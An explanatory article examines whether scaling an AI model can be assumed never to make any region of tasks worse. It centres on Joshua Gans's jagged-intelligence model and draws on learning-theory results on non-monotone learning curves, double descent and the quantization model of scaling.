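# When can scaling be assumed not to make any region of an AI model worse?

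## The assumption that scaling makes no region worse

Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* defines scaling as making an AI model larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Scaled-up models usually score better on average. Some accounts of AI progress also assume monotone improvement, which means that the bigger model is at least as good as its predecessor on every kind of task, so scaling adds competence without shifting errors from one kind of task to another. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, included this assumption in a model of AI adoption in January 2026 and called it "monotonic scaling". The assumption matters most to people who have a model that does a job acceptably and must decide whether to switch to a newer one.

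One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many developers, compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase, a set of long knowledge-work assignments. Astra came out about 90 Elo points ahead, which on the usual scale means winning roughly 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Its analysis and its scores against the graders' rubrics improved, but its rating for presentation quality fell below that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which still led every model on that measure. A team that uses the model mainly to produce polished documents may well have been worse off after upgrading, even though the overall score rose.

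How much the average rose depends on which average is used. On Artificial Analysis's broad Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose modestly, but Astra was still worse than Sol at one skill.

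The next upgrade drew similar complaints. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had climbed to second place on the Intelligence Index with 62 points, but that developers found it unstable, poor at communicating and more prone to hallucination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone. Much of this evidence is based on impressions rather than matched measurements, so it is weaker than the presentation ratings.

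None of these cases isolates scaling. A release, meaning a new model version that a company offers in place of an older one, usually changes much more than size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to work on pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts at tasks) and alignment (which shapes behavior towards what people intend). Any of the three could have caused the loss of Astra's presentation skills. The cases do show that the kind of loss to look for is a loss in a region. A region is a set of similar tasks, such as a subject, a language, a skill or a workflow, over which one can average performance.

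A single model can perform much better in some regions than in others. The researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence" in 2024. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note on the history of the term, traces the image to a 2023 paper co-written by Ethan Mollick, about a "jagged technological frontier" where AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that look about as hard. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. They express a model's score on each task as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capped at three either way. Their jaggedness index is the spread of those numbers across tasks. In their two-task illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50.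 Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, scoring 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and is also less jagged, with an index of 0.91.

A newer model can be less jagged than its predecessor and still be worse at some tasks. If mathematics had dropped to 0.5 while visual reasoning rose to 0.5, the jaggedness index would have been zero, indicating a perfectly smooth profile, but the newer model would have been much worse at mathematics. Monotone improvement is a relation between two models, while jaggedness describes one model at one moment. Defining monotone improvement precisely requires a model of the whole task space.

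### Gans's model

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all tasks on a line, where tasks farther apart are less similar. Real tasks differ in many ways, but he uses a single dimension because it gives exact formulas. Each task x has one correct numerical answer, Y(x), which varies along the line as a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk). The difference between the answers to two tasks is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, with variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Similar tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but a small change in the task can still change the answer noticeably.

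The AI has the correct answer only at certain tasks. These knowledge points fall at random along the line of tasks with an average density λ (a Poisson process), so the average gap between neighbors is 1/λ. Gans uses λ to measure coverage. An increase in λ represents anything that brings knowledge points closer together, including more parameters, more training data and better document retrieval.

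Faced with a task x between two known points u and v, the model interpolates. It draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value at x, which is the best guess anyone could make from those two facts. The expected error, meaning the average squared error to be expected given what the model knows, is

V(x) = (x − u)(v − x)/(v − u).

To derive the formula, let a be the distance from u to x and b the distance from x to v. The true answer changes by a random amount A, with variance a, between u and x, and by an independent random amount B, with variance b, between x and v. The model is given only the total A + B, and it assigns the fraction a/(a + b) of that total to the interval from u to x. Its error at x is then (bA − aB)/(a + b), which has variance (b²a + a²b)/(a + b)² = ab/(a + b).

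In a gap of length 8, with known points at 0 and 8, the expected error is zero at either end. It is 1 × 7/8, or 0.875, at x = 1, rises to 1.5 at x = 2, and peaks at 2 in the middle, at x = 4. The average expected error over a gap of length X is X/6, which here is about 1.33.

The user compares the AI with some other way of doing the task, whose value Gans sets at zero. Using the AI on task x is worth

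U(x) = 1 − V(x)/q,

where q is the user's error tolerance, the expected error at which the AI is worth no more than the alternative. A low q means high stakes or expensive checking. Someone with q = 1.5 gains from using the model within two steps of either end of the gap and loses in the four units between, where the payoff bottoms out at −1/3. Someone with q = 2 can safely use it across the entire gap.

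Only users who can see V(x) can do that sorting. Most users cannot, and Gans shows that the average gap misleads them. He illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the knowledge points fall at random, the gap around a typical task averages 2/λ, twice the overall average of 1/λ, and the average expected error is 1/(3λ). A user who must accept or reject the model as a whole should accept it only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

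Scaling, in this setting, is a rise in λ. Suppose it gives the model of the earlier example one new known point, at the middle of the gap of length 8. For a user with q = 1.5 the results are as follows (the right half of the gap mirrors the left):

| Task | Expected error before | Expected error after | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| x = 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 |
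| x = 3 | 1.875 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| x = 4 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |

The new point makes no task worse, but the gains are very unequal. It barely helps at x = 1, while at x = 4 success goes from unlikely to certain.

### What Assumption 6 says

Gans's sixth assumption, which he labels "monotonic scaling", says that scaling from a density λ₀ to a higher density λ₁ "adds coverage rather than reshuffling it". He then draws the consequence. With V₀ for the expected error before the update and V₁ for the expected error after it,

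V₁(x) ≤ V₀(x) for every task x.

The inequality is weak, so it allows scaling to leave the expected error unchanged on any number of tasks, but not to raise it anywhere.

In the line-and-points model, Gans does not need to assume that scaling makes no region worse, because he adds the new points to the old ones and an extra point can only narrow the gap around a task. He needs the assumption later in the paper, where he turns to how users learn what a model is good for. There he lets V be any map of reliability, however jagged, so the inequality no longer follows from the setup. He notes that the assumption is consistent with his baseline model, which is a fair argument that it is coherent but not evidence that real models satisfy it. Gans does not present it as a measured fact.

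Gans makes this assumption to isolate one cause of slow adoption. In this part of the paper, users try tasks, check the results with some noise, and gradually learn where the model is reliable. When the model is updated, they carry over what they learned about the old version. They may be slow to give the new version more work because they don't know what has improved, or because they have good reason to fear that something has got worse. Gans wants to study only the first cause. If updates could worsen some regions, he writes, "slow adoption could be optimal for risk reasons even with perfect information", meaning even for users who knew the expected error of both versions at every task. Assumption 6 rules this out. Any task that was safe to delegate stays safe, so if users fail to collect gains, it must be because they don't know about them. His main result here is that some gains can go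 unexplored forever.

The assumption is sensible for a theorist to make, but the result about slow adoption depends heavily on it. Anyone who applies that result to actual upgrades also assumes that those upgrades never make anything worse, which is a claim about AI systems rather than about users.

The assumption also has to cover more than different kinds of question. By this point in the paper, Gans defines a task partly by its prompt wording, tool configuration, retrieval settings and input format. So the inequality has to hold for every phrasing a user might have settled on, including prompts tuned over months to the quirks of the old version. A model that improves in every school subject could still violate the assumption by doing worse on one company's prompt template.

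### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a new model is "better" may mean any of four things. From weakest to strongest:

- The average improves: across all tasks, mean expected error is no higher than before.
- Every region improves: mean expected error is no higher within any subject, language, skill or workflow.
- Expected error falls, or at least does not rise, at every single task.
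- No single answer gets worse: on every task the new answer is at least as close to the truth as the old one.

Gans assumes monotone improvement, meaning that scaling does not raise expected error on any task. If this holds, no region gets worse, and neither does the average. The converses fail. As his own bridge shows, the average can improve while a region gets worse, and a region can improve while a task in it gets worse.

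Put known points at 0, 2 and 10, which gives one gap of 2 and one of 8. Now move the middle point from 2 to 5, so that both gaps are 5 long. The average expected error over the whole stretch drops from 1.13 to 0.83. But the model used to know the answer at task 2 perfectly, and its expected error there is now 2 × 3/5, or 1.2. Across the tasks from 0 to 2 the average more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.73. This is reshuffling in its simplest form: the model has better coverage overall and has lost something it had. (Gans does discuss evening out a model's coverage, under the name "regularity", and he treats it as a separate investment from scaling. The example suggests he is right to keep them apart, because evening out a fixed number of points is not monotone.)

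Whether any region got worse in this example depends on how wide the regions are. Every region improved if one region runs from 0 to 10, but a region clearly declined if the tasks from 0 to 2 count as a separate one. A report that a new model improved in all of its test categories is therefore more informative when the categories are narrow, though even a very narrow category can improve overall while performance on one of its tasks goes from perfect to poor.

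Average error depends on the mix of tasks, and each user has a different mix, so a lower average doesn't guarantee that every user will benefit from the upgrade. Monotone improvement means that expected error doesn't rise on any task, so no user's average error rises, whatever their mix. If expected error rises on even one task, a user who mostly does that task can be worse off.

The assumption allows individual answers to get worse, even in the baseline model, where Gans can prove the inequality at every task. In the earlier gap from 0 to 8, suppose the known answers at both ends are 0 and the old model's answer of 0 at task 2 is exactly right. Scaling then adds the answer at task 4, which is 2. The model now interpolates between 0 and 2 and gives 1 at task 2, where the correct answer is still 0. The expected error there fell from 1.5 to 1.0, but the realised error, the error of the answer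 actually given, rose from 0 to 1.

This case is not rare. The old and new errors at task 2 both follow bell curves with known variances and a known correlation, so we can calculate how often the new answer is worse than the old one. This happens about 39% of the time, even though the newer model is better informed at that task. When the old answer was right partly by luck, better information can move the new answer further from the truth.

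So a counterexample to Gans would have to be a decline in average performance across a whole region, larger than the measurement noise, after an update that only scaled the model. A single question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is not enough. Astra's presentation rating is the right kind of evidence because it summarizes work on many assignments, but it isn't a counterexample because OpenAI also changed the training methods.

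### Why performance stays uneven even if nothing gets worse

In Gans's model, scaling makes no region worse, but it shrinks weak spots without removing them. Adding a support in the middle of each span of the bridge doubles the density of supports and shortens the spans from 2 and 8 meters to 1 and 4. Expected error rises nowhere, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance, and the peak error on a long span is still four times the peak on a short one (1 against 0.25, down from 2 against 0.5). A user with an error tolerance of 0.8 still loses in the middle of the long spans, though by much less.

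The same holds when the points fall at random. The standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their mean at every density, so all gaps shrink in proportion and their relative unevenness doesn't change. For example, the share of tasks whose expected error exceeds twice the average is the same for a small model and for one a thousand times denser. The share that exceeds a fixed tolerance q, which is the share a user cares about, does fall as the model grows. Econlib accurately sums up the model as showing that scaling raises average performance without eliminating surprises. But the surprises that remain were already present in the smaller model. A new one could appear where the model used to be reliable only if coverage moved, which Assumption 6 rules out.

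Gans says in The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), "The jaggedness of AI means that the problems can come from anywhere". A user who encounters a failure after an upgrade often cannot tell whether the old version would have failed there too. To find out, they would have to run both versions on the same tasks.

The assumption appears in the January 2026 version of Gans's paper and may not be a permanent part of his theory. The retitled version distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), drops scaling from the abstract and focuses on benchmarks. A benchmark scores a system on one mix of tasks, but each organisation has its own mix, and deployment goes worse than the benchmark suggested exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks the system handles worst. This headline result compares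 two mixes of tasks for a single model, so it does not need Assumption 6 and would hold even if updates made some regions worse. The abstract does not show whether the body of the paper keeps the assumption, and the January version remains the one to cite for it.

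## When theory guarantees it and when it does not

In Gans's line-and-points model, scaling provably makes no region worse, but the proof relies on three conditions that real AI systems may not meet. Without them, scaling can make a model worse at some tasks, and sometimes even worse on average.

### Gans's proof

In Proposition 3, Gans raises the density of known points from λ₀ to Sλ₀, where S > 1. The larger model keeps every point the smaller one had and adds an independent Poisson scattering of new points with density (S − 1)λ₀. Combining two independent Poisson scatterings gives another whose density is the sum of theirs, so the larger model's points have density Sλ₀.

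Take any task x, and let L and R be the distances from x to the nearest known points on its left and right. The expected error at x is LR/(L + R), which is the same as

V(x) = 1/(1/L + 1/R).

In this form, V(x) falls when either distance shrinks. A new point inside the gap around x becomes the nearest neighbor on its side, so L or R shrinks, while a point outside the gap changes neither. The expected error at x therefore falls or stays the same, and this holds for every task x.

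The argument needs three conditions:

- Nested knowledge: the larger model knows everything the smaller one knew, plus more.
- A correct model of the world: LR/(L + R) is the expected error only if answers really do vary along the line as a Brownian motion.
- Optimal use of the knowledge: the AI gives the best guess that its known points allow.

The tasks do not have to lie on a single line, however. Viering and Loog's review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), gives the same result for Gaussian processes in general, as long as the larger training set contains the smaller one. A Gaussian process is a model of an unknown function in which the values at any set of points follow a joint bell curve, and Brownian motion is one example.

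### Good's theorem about free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result of this kind in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes it as a proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. He finds the same argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

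The reasoning is simple. Someone who is about to learn a result e could plan to ignore it and choose whatever act A looks best now. That plan is worth exactly as much as deciding now, so the best plan that takes account of e cannot be worth less:

Σ P(e) · max EU(A | e) ≥ max EU(A),

where the sum runs over the possible results, EU is expected utility and each maximum is over the available acts. In Gans's setting, the act is the answer the AI gives, the utility is minus the squared error, and the evidence is the extra known points.

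The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. The theorem is usually restricted to cases where gathering the evidence takes no time, money or other resources and doesn't change the outcomes the agent cares about. The first restriction matters for AI upgrades because a user could lose by switching to a larger model that is slower or more expensive, even if its expected error were lower at every task.

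Good's result is also weaker than Gans's in one respect, because it averages over the possible evidence. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test gives the right result 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Before the test, a model that puts the probability of disease at 0.01 has an expected squared error of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. After a negative result, the expected error is close to zero. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 0.5 and the expected error is 0.25. Averaged over both results, the expected error halves to about 0.005, but it rises 25-fold for the 2% of patients who test positive.

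However, the positive result has shown that this patient's case is harder than it looked, without making the model worse. Judged on the same evidence, the old answer of 0.01 has an expected error of 0.49, so the new answer is much better. This problem never arises with Gaussian models, because their uncertainty depends on where the known points lie and not on the answers found there. In other settings, a fair comparison requires judging both versions on the same information.

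### If scaling redraws what the model knows

Gans's Assumption 6 ensures that knowledge is nested. He does not work out what happens without nesting, but his model makes it easy to calculate how often a task would end up in a longer gap than before. The calculation assumes that the larger model has S times as many known points, in random positions unrelated to the old ones.

The gap around a task is the sum of its distances to the known points on its left and right. Each distance follows an exponential distribution with average 1/λ, so the sum follows a Gamma(2) distribution, the same as the waiting time for the second event in a random stream that averages λ events per unit of time.

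So imagine two such streams, an old one with rate λ and a new one with rate Sλ. The task falls in a longer gap than before if the old stream reaches its second event first. Each event in the combined stream comes from the old stream with probability p = λ/(λ + Sλ) = 1/(S + 1), independently of the others. This makes it a best-of-three match. The old stream wins two–nil with probability p², or two–one with probability 2p²(1 − p), and the total is

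3p² − 2p³.

| Increase in coverage (S) | Average expected error, relative to before | Chance that a task falls in a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 26% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.03% |

When coverage doubles, p is 1/3 and the chance that a task falls in a longer gap than before is 7/27, or about 26%, even though the average expected error halves.

The expected error can fall even when the gap gets longer, because the task may now lie closer to one end. Integrating numerically over the gap length and the task's position gives about a 31% chance that the expected error rises when coverage doubles. This is slightly higher than the chance of a longer gap, because a task that was right next to a known point will usually end up farther from the nearest one.

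The average expected error is 1/(3Sλ) whether the larger model keeps the old points or redraws them all. A scaling law, meaning a smooth fall in average error as models grow, is therefore no evidence that a larger model keeps everything the smaller one knew. Real scaling probably falls somewhere between keeping all the points and redrawing them all. The table suggests that redrawing would be a much bigger problem for modest upgrades than for very large ones.

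### Why the guarantee does not cover single answers

Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers expected error, not realised error. Gans's model is again enough to work out how much the difference matters.

Suppose an update lowers the expected error at a task from a + b to a. The old model's realised error equals the new model's error plus the amount by which the update moved the answer. These two quantities follow independent bell curves with variances a and b. (If they were correlated, the new model could have used the correlation to improve its answer, so it would not have been making optimal use of its knowledge.) The new answer is further from the truth when the new error and the move have opposite signs and the error is more than half the size of the move. The ratio of two independent bell-curve variables follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives the probability:

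1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(½√(b/a)).

In the earlier example, the expected error at task 2 fell from 1.5 to 1.0, so a is 1 and b is 0.5, which gives the 39% found there. The chance depends only on the share of the expected error that the update removes:

| Share of expected error removed | Chance that the new answer is worse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% |
| One third | 39% |
| Half | 35% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 6% |

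A modest upgrade that satisfies monotone improvement will still move a large minority of answers further from the truth. Many of these changes will be too small to make a right answer wrong, but some will be large enough to do so.

Averaging over tasks mostly solves this problem. If the expected error on each of 100 unrelated tasks falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the chance that their average realised error rises is less than 1 in 1,000. A counterexample therefore has to come from a whole region.

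The tasks do have to be unrelated, however. *The Shape of Learning Curves* gives an example in which a perfectly rational learner gets worse at a whole family of predictions. The learner starts with no idea how biased a coin is, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2. The coin happens to be fair, so this is already the best possible forecast. After one flip, Bayes' rule moves the forecast to 1/3 or 2/3, which raises the expected logarithmic loss from 0.69 to 0.75 for every later flip. The flip still helps on average over all the coins the learner might have faced. But forecasts for this coin are temporarily worse, and testing on more flips of it won't average out the increase.

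### When even the average gets worse

The two remaining conditions are a correct model of the world and optimal use of knowledge. The earlier gap of length 8, where the expected error in the middle is 2, shows why the first is needed. If an update adds an answer there from an unreliable source whose mistakes have a variance of 3, and the AI treats that answer as exact, the expected error rises to 3. The extra data does harm only because the AI is wrong about how reliable the source is. With a correct view of the source, it would have balanced the new answer against the old interpolation, and the expected error would have fallen to 1.2.

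Standard learning methods can fail in the same way on average across all tasks. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call a learner monotone if one more training example never raises its expected error, averaged over the training sets it might receive. They studied learners that pick whatever fits the training data best, including ordinary least squares. They proved that when such a learner fits a linear model without an intercept, there are problems at any sample size on which one more example raises its expected error.

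One of their examples uses a line through the origin and two kinds of data point. Nearly all points have input 0.1 and output 1, which a slope of 10 fits exactly. One point in 100,000 has input 1 and output 1, which needs a slope of 1. A learner trained on a single example almost surely gets a common point, and then predicts nearly every point correctly. With 100 examples, the training data is about a hundred times as likely to include a rare point, and a single rare point pulls the slope down to about 5.5, which makes the predictions wrong for all the common points. Working this through gives an expected error about 24% higher with 100 examples than with one. The error falls again once there are enough common points to outweigh the rare one.

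No line through the origin fits both kinds of point, so this learner's model is wrong for the data. Regularization, the usual remedy, penalizes extreme solutions, but it does not reliably help. Loog and colleagues found a case in which adding it made a monotone learner non-monotone. They also point out that their results don't contradict the standard guarantees of learning theory. Those guarantees set an upper bound on the error, and although the bound falls as data grows, the error can still rise while staying below it.

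Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, shows that a correct model of the world is not enough either. In his example the truth really is linear, with 1,000 unknown coefficients and a little noise in the observations, and each new example adds to the old ones. The learner finds the coefficients that fit the training data exactly, choosing the smallest ones when there are many possibilities. His approximate formulas give the following errors, not counting the unavoidable noise:

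| Training examples | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 999 | about 10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 examples to 990 makes the error about five times as large, and as bad as it would be with no data at all. With far fewer examples than coefficients, many solutions fit the data exactly, and some of them have small coefficients. With as many examples as coefficients, only one solution fits, and its coefficients must be huge to reproduce the noise. With more examples than that, no solution fits exactly, so the learner has to average out the noise.

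The only condition not met here is optimal use of the knowledge, because a learner that allowed for noise would not fit every example exactly.

The same peak appears when the model grows and the data stays fixed, which is the case closest to what AI developers mean by scaling. Error falls, rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Nakkiran notes that researchers have observed this pattern, called double descent, in linear regression, random forests and modern neural networks. Average error can rise only if expected error rises on some tasks, so each of these cases also violates monotone improvement.

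Better tuning can remove the peak in some settings. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon and Karkada, 2023) proves that the test error of random feature regression, which is equivalent to a shallow neural network in which only the last layer learns, falls steadily with both more features and more data, provided the developer tunes the regularization optimally. Because this result is about average error, it does not rule out some region getting worse.

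*The Shape of Learning Curves* describes classifiers that perform best with a limited amount of data and never do as well again with more, a pattern known as dipping. The review suggests that negative transfer, where more data from one domain harms performance in another, is a form of dipping. Dipping requires both a wrong model of the world and a mismatch between what the learner optimizes and what the evaluator measures. Both conditions seem common in AI development, where training usually optimizes a proxy for what users want.

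How often does any of this happen in practice? Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained a range of standard learners on 265 datasets with gradually increasing amounts of data. About 14% of the learning curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose at some point or that the improvement did not slow down smoothly. The rate depended heavily on the learner:

| Learner | Ill-behaved curves |
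|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.9% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |

Error rose in a smaller share of the curves, since the count also includes curves that only had the wrong shape. But the test was strict, because Yan and colleagues counted the largest rise between any two training-set sizes only if it remained significant after correcting for the many comparisons. Their datasets are small tables of numbers and categories, so the rates are weak evidence about large language models. Still, the results suggest that rising error also occurs outside constructed examples.

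### Forcing a learner to be monotone

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured in their 1996 textbook that no classifier could both improve with every increase in data and eventually reach the best possible accuracy on any problem. Pestov disproved this in 2021 for problems with two classes. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, then proved more generally that a wrapper can make any classification algorithm monotone without access to its internal workings.

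The obvious approach is to compare the new classifier with the old one on held-out examples and keep whichever does better. An earlier method, in *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019), does this with a statistical test and achieves monotone curves with high probability. It can't give a full guarantee because the test is sometimes wrong. If the old classifier errs 10% of the time, the new one errs 12% of the time, and there is a 5% chance of switching by mistake, the expected error rises from 10% to 10.1%.

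Bousquet and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately making the early classifiers a little worse. Their wrapper replaces some answers with random ones, and replaces fewer as data accumulates. The improvement from reducing this noise offsets the risk of a mistaken switch. Random answers would, however, improve a classifier that does worse than chance. For two-class problems, the wrapper handles this by also considering the classifier that always gives the opposite answer.

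The loss of accuracy is moderate in theory but could be large in practice. With m training examples, the monotone version's error is about what the original's would be with between m/30 and m examples, plus a penalty that shrinks roughly as √(log m/m). In the worst case, a developer might need about thirty times as much data for the same accuracy.

The guarantee also covers less than Gans assumes. It applies to expected error averaged over all tasks and possible training sets, so one region can get worse while others improve, and a particular training run can turn out worse than the last. The theorem shows that non-monotone averages are avoidable, but it does not guarantee that a model won't get worse for a user with a narrow set of tasks.

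### Theories that imply monotone improvement

Some theories of scaling have monotone improvement built in. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn indivisible pieces called quanta. Each is a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill that a network either has or lacks. In this model, well-trained networks learn quanta in order of how often they help, so a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus some that are useful less often.

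Knowledge is nested here too, because if the small network has skills 1 to n, the large one has skills 1 to some higher number. As long as each skill lowers the error on the examples that use it and doesn't raise it on others, no example gets worse.

The theory also explains why average loss improves smoothly. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Once a network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is above its floor by an amount proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss follows the same power law in network size. They measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia family of language models. Under the theory, this means that learning ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the loss above the floor, because the remaining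 skills are rarely useful.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Networks succeeded on more subtasks as network size or the amount of data grew, "roughly in order of their frequency". Performance on individual subtasks jumped suddenly, but these jumps averaged out to a smooth curve. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied data. The researchers suggest that the random starting weights may influence which skills a network learns. If so, two networks of different sizes would share the common skills but could differ in the rarer ones, which would be a mild form of redrawing.

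In this theory, the order of learning and monotone improvement also depend on the mix of training data staying reasonably stable. A network learns a skill once the training set contains enough examples of it. A developer who doubles the dataset but cuts a skill's share of it to a third ends up with a third fewer examples of that skill, which may be too few for the network to learn it.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling may change what networks learn altogether, "rather than simply adding additional quanta". The quantization model's good fit to average loss does not settle this, for the same reason as in Gans's model. A network that swapped some rare skills for others equally rare would have the same average loss. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the fit to averages is incomplete, because the quantization model predicts the exponent for network size accurately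 but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

Item response models make the assumption in a different way. Psychologists developed them to score exams. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that test-taker m answers item b correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−λ_b(θ_m − δ_b))),

where θ_m is the test-taker's ability, δ_b is the item's difficulty, and λ_b, the discrimination, is how sharply success depends on ability. (This λ has nothing to do with Gans's density.) If λ_b is positive for every item, a more able test-taker has a better chance on every item. With AI models as the test-takers, that is monotone improvement in ability.

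Several widely used measures of AI progress have this structure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks by estimating one capability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing, and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

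*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by modeling each benchmark score as a linear function of capability plus noise, with a positive slope required for all 40 benchmarks. The median correlation between actual and fitted scores across benchmarks is 0.88, and the minimum is 0.70. At the median, the single capability number leaves about 23% of the variation in scores unexplained. With that much noise, a model half a standard deviation more capable than another would still score lower on a typical benchmark roughly a quarter of the time.

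Some of that noise is measurement error, and some could be real regional losses. The item response model treats both the same way. If a new release is better at coding and worse at writing, its capability number falls between what its coding and writing scores alone would give, and the drop in writing becomes part of the noise term.

Researchers can check for violations by looking for reversed items, on which more capable models do worse. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which constructs tests for AI systems that operate in physical spaces, includes such a check, fitting a two-parameter model to the results of 11 AI models. Test designers often take a reversed item as a sign of a faulty question, such as one with the wrong answer marked as correct. That is usually sensible, but if they drop such items without investigating, they may also discard evidence that stronger models have become worse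 at something. A rising capability index is good evidence of improvement on average, but it isn't evidence that no region got worse, because that is an assumption of the model used to calculate it.

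## Slow adoption when users do not know what has improved

Even when a new version is at least as good as the old one at every task, its users benefit only if they give it the tasks it has become good at. Gans uses monotone improvement to study users who don't know which tasks those are.

### How users decide what to delegate

In this part of the model, a user who checks the AI's work on a task x observes the expected error V(x) plus random noise. The user believes that similar tasks have similar reliability, so checking one task also gives them information about similar ones. Gans represents these beliefs as a Gaussian process, which gives the user a best estimate μ(x) of the error on every task and a standard deviation s(x) around that estimate.

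The user delegates a task only if

μ(x) + √β · s(x) ≤ q,

where β measures caution and q is the error tolerance. The left side is a cautious upper estimate of the error. With β = 4, for example, the best estimate has to be at least two standard deviations below q. Gans chose this rule because organizations that face liability want strong evidence that delegating is safe, and a favorable best guess isn't enough for them. Under the rule, a user may refuse a task because the AI is bad at it or simply because they know too little about it.

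When a new version arrives, the user carries over these beliefs unchanged.

For example, an office with q = 1 and β = 4 has three kinds of work. It has checked many letters and a few contract summaries, but it has never tried the AI on its accounts.

| Region | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Cautious estimate | True error, old version | True error, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
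| Contract summaries | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Accounts | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The office delegates only letters. After the update, its payoff per letter rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Delegating an accounting task would now gain 0.8 instead of losing 0.6, but the office cannot know this, and its cautious estimate for accounts is still 2.0. If the three kinds of work are equally common, the office gains an average of 0.3 per task from the new version, while a fully informed user would gain 0.73.

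### The abstention trap

Proposition 14 states when such gains stay hidden. It assumes that experience with a task is informative only about tasks within a distance ℓ of it, and that after the update the user gets feedback only on the tasks they delegate.

Two possible updates might be identical at every task within ℓ of one the user has checked before, while the second also improves tasks outside that area. The user starts with the same beliefs in both cases, so they pick the same first task. The error there is the same, so, given the same noise, they get the same feedback, form the same new beliefs and make the same next choice. This continues until the user first tries a task outside the familiar area. If they never do, the extra improvement gives them no benefit. Gans calls this the "abstention trap". In the example, an update that left accounts at 1.6 would have looked the same to the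 office as the one that made them usable.

The formal statement covers only tasks beyond the range of all past experience. But the same reasoning applies to an office that delegated its accounts to the old version, got bad results and gave up. It will not get new feedback on accounts unless its beliefs about some task it still delegates affect what it believes about accounts.

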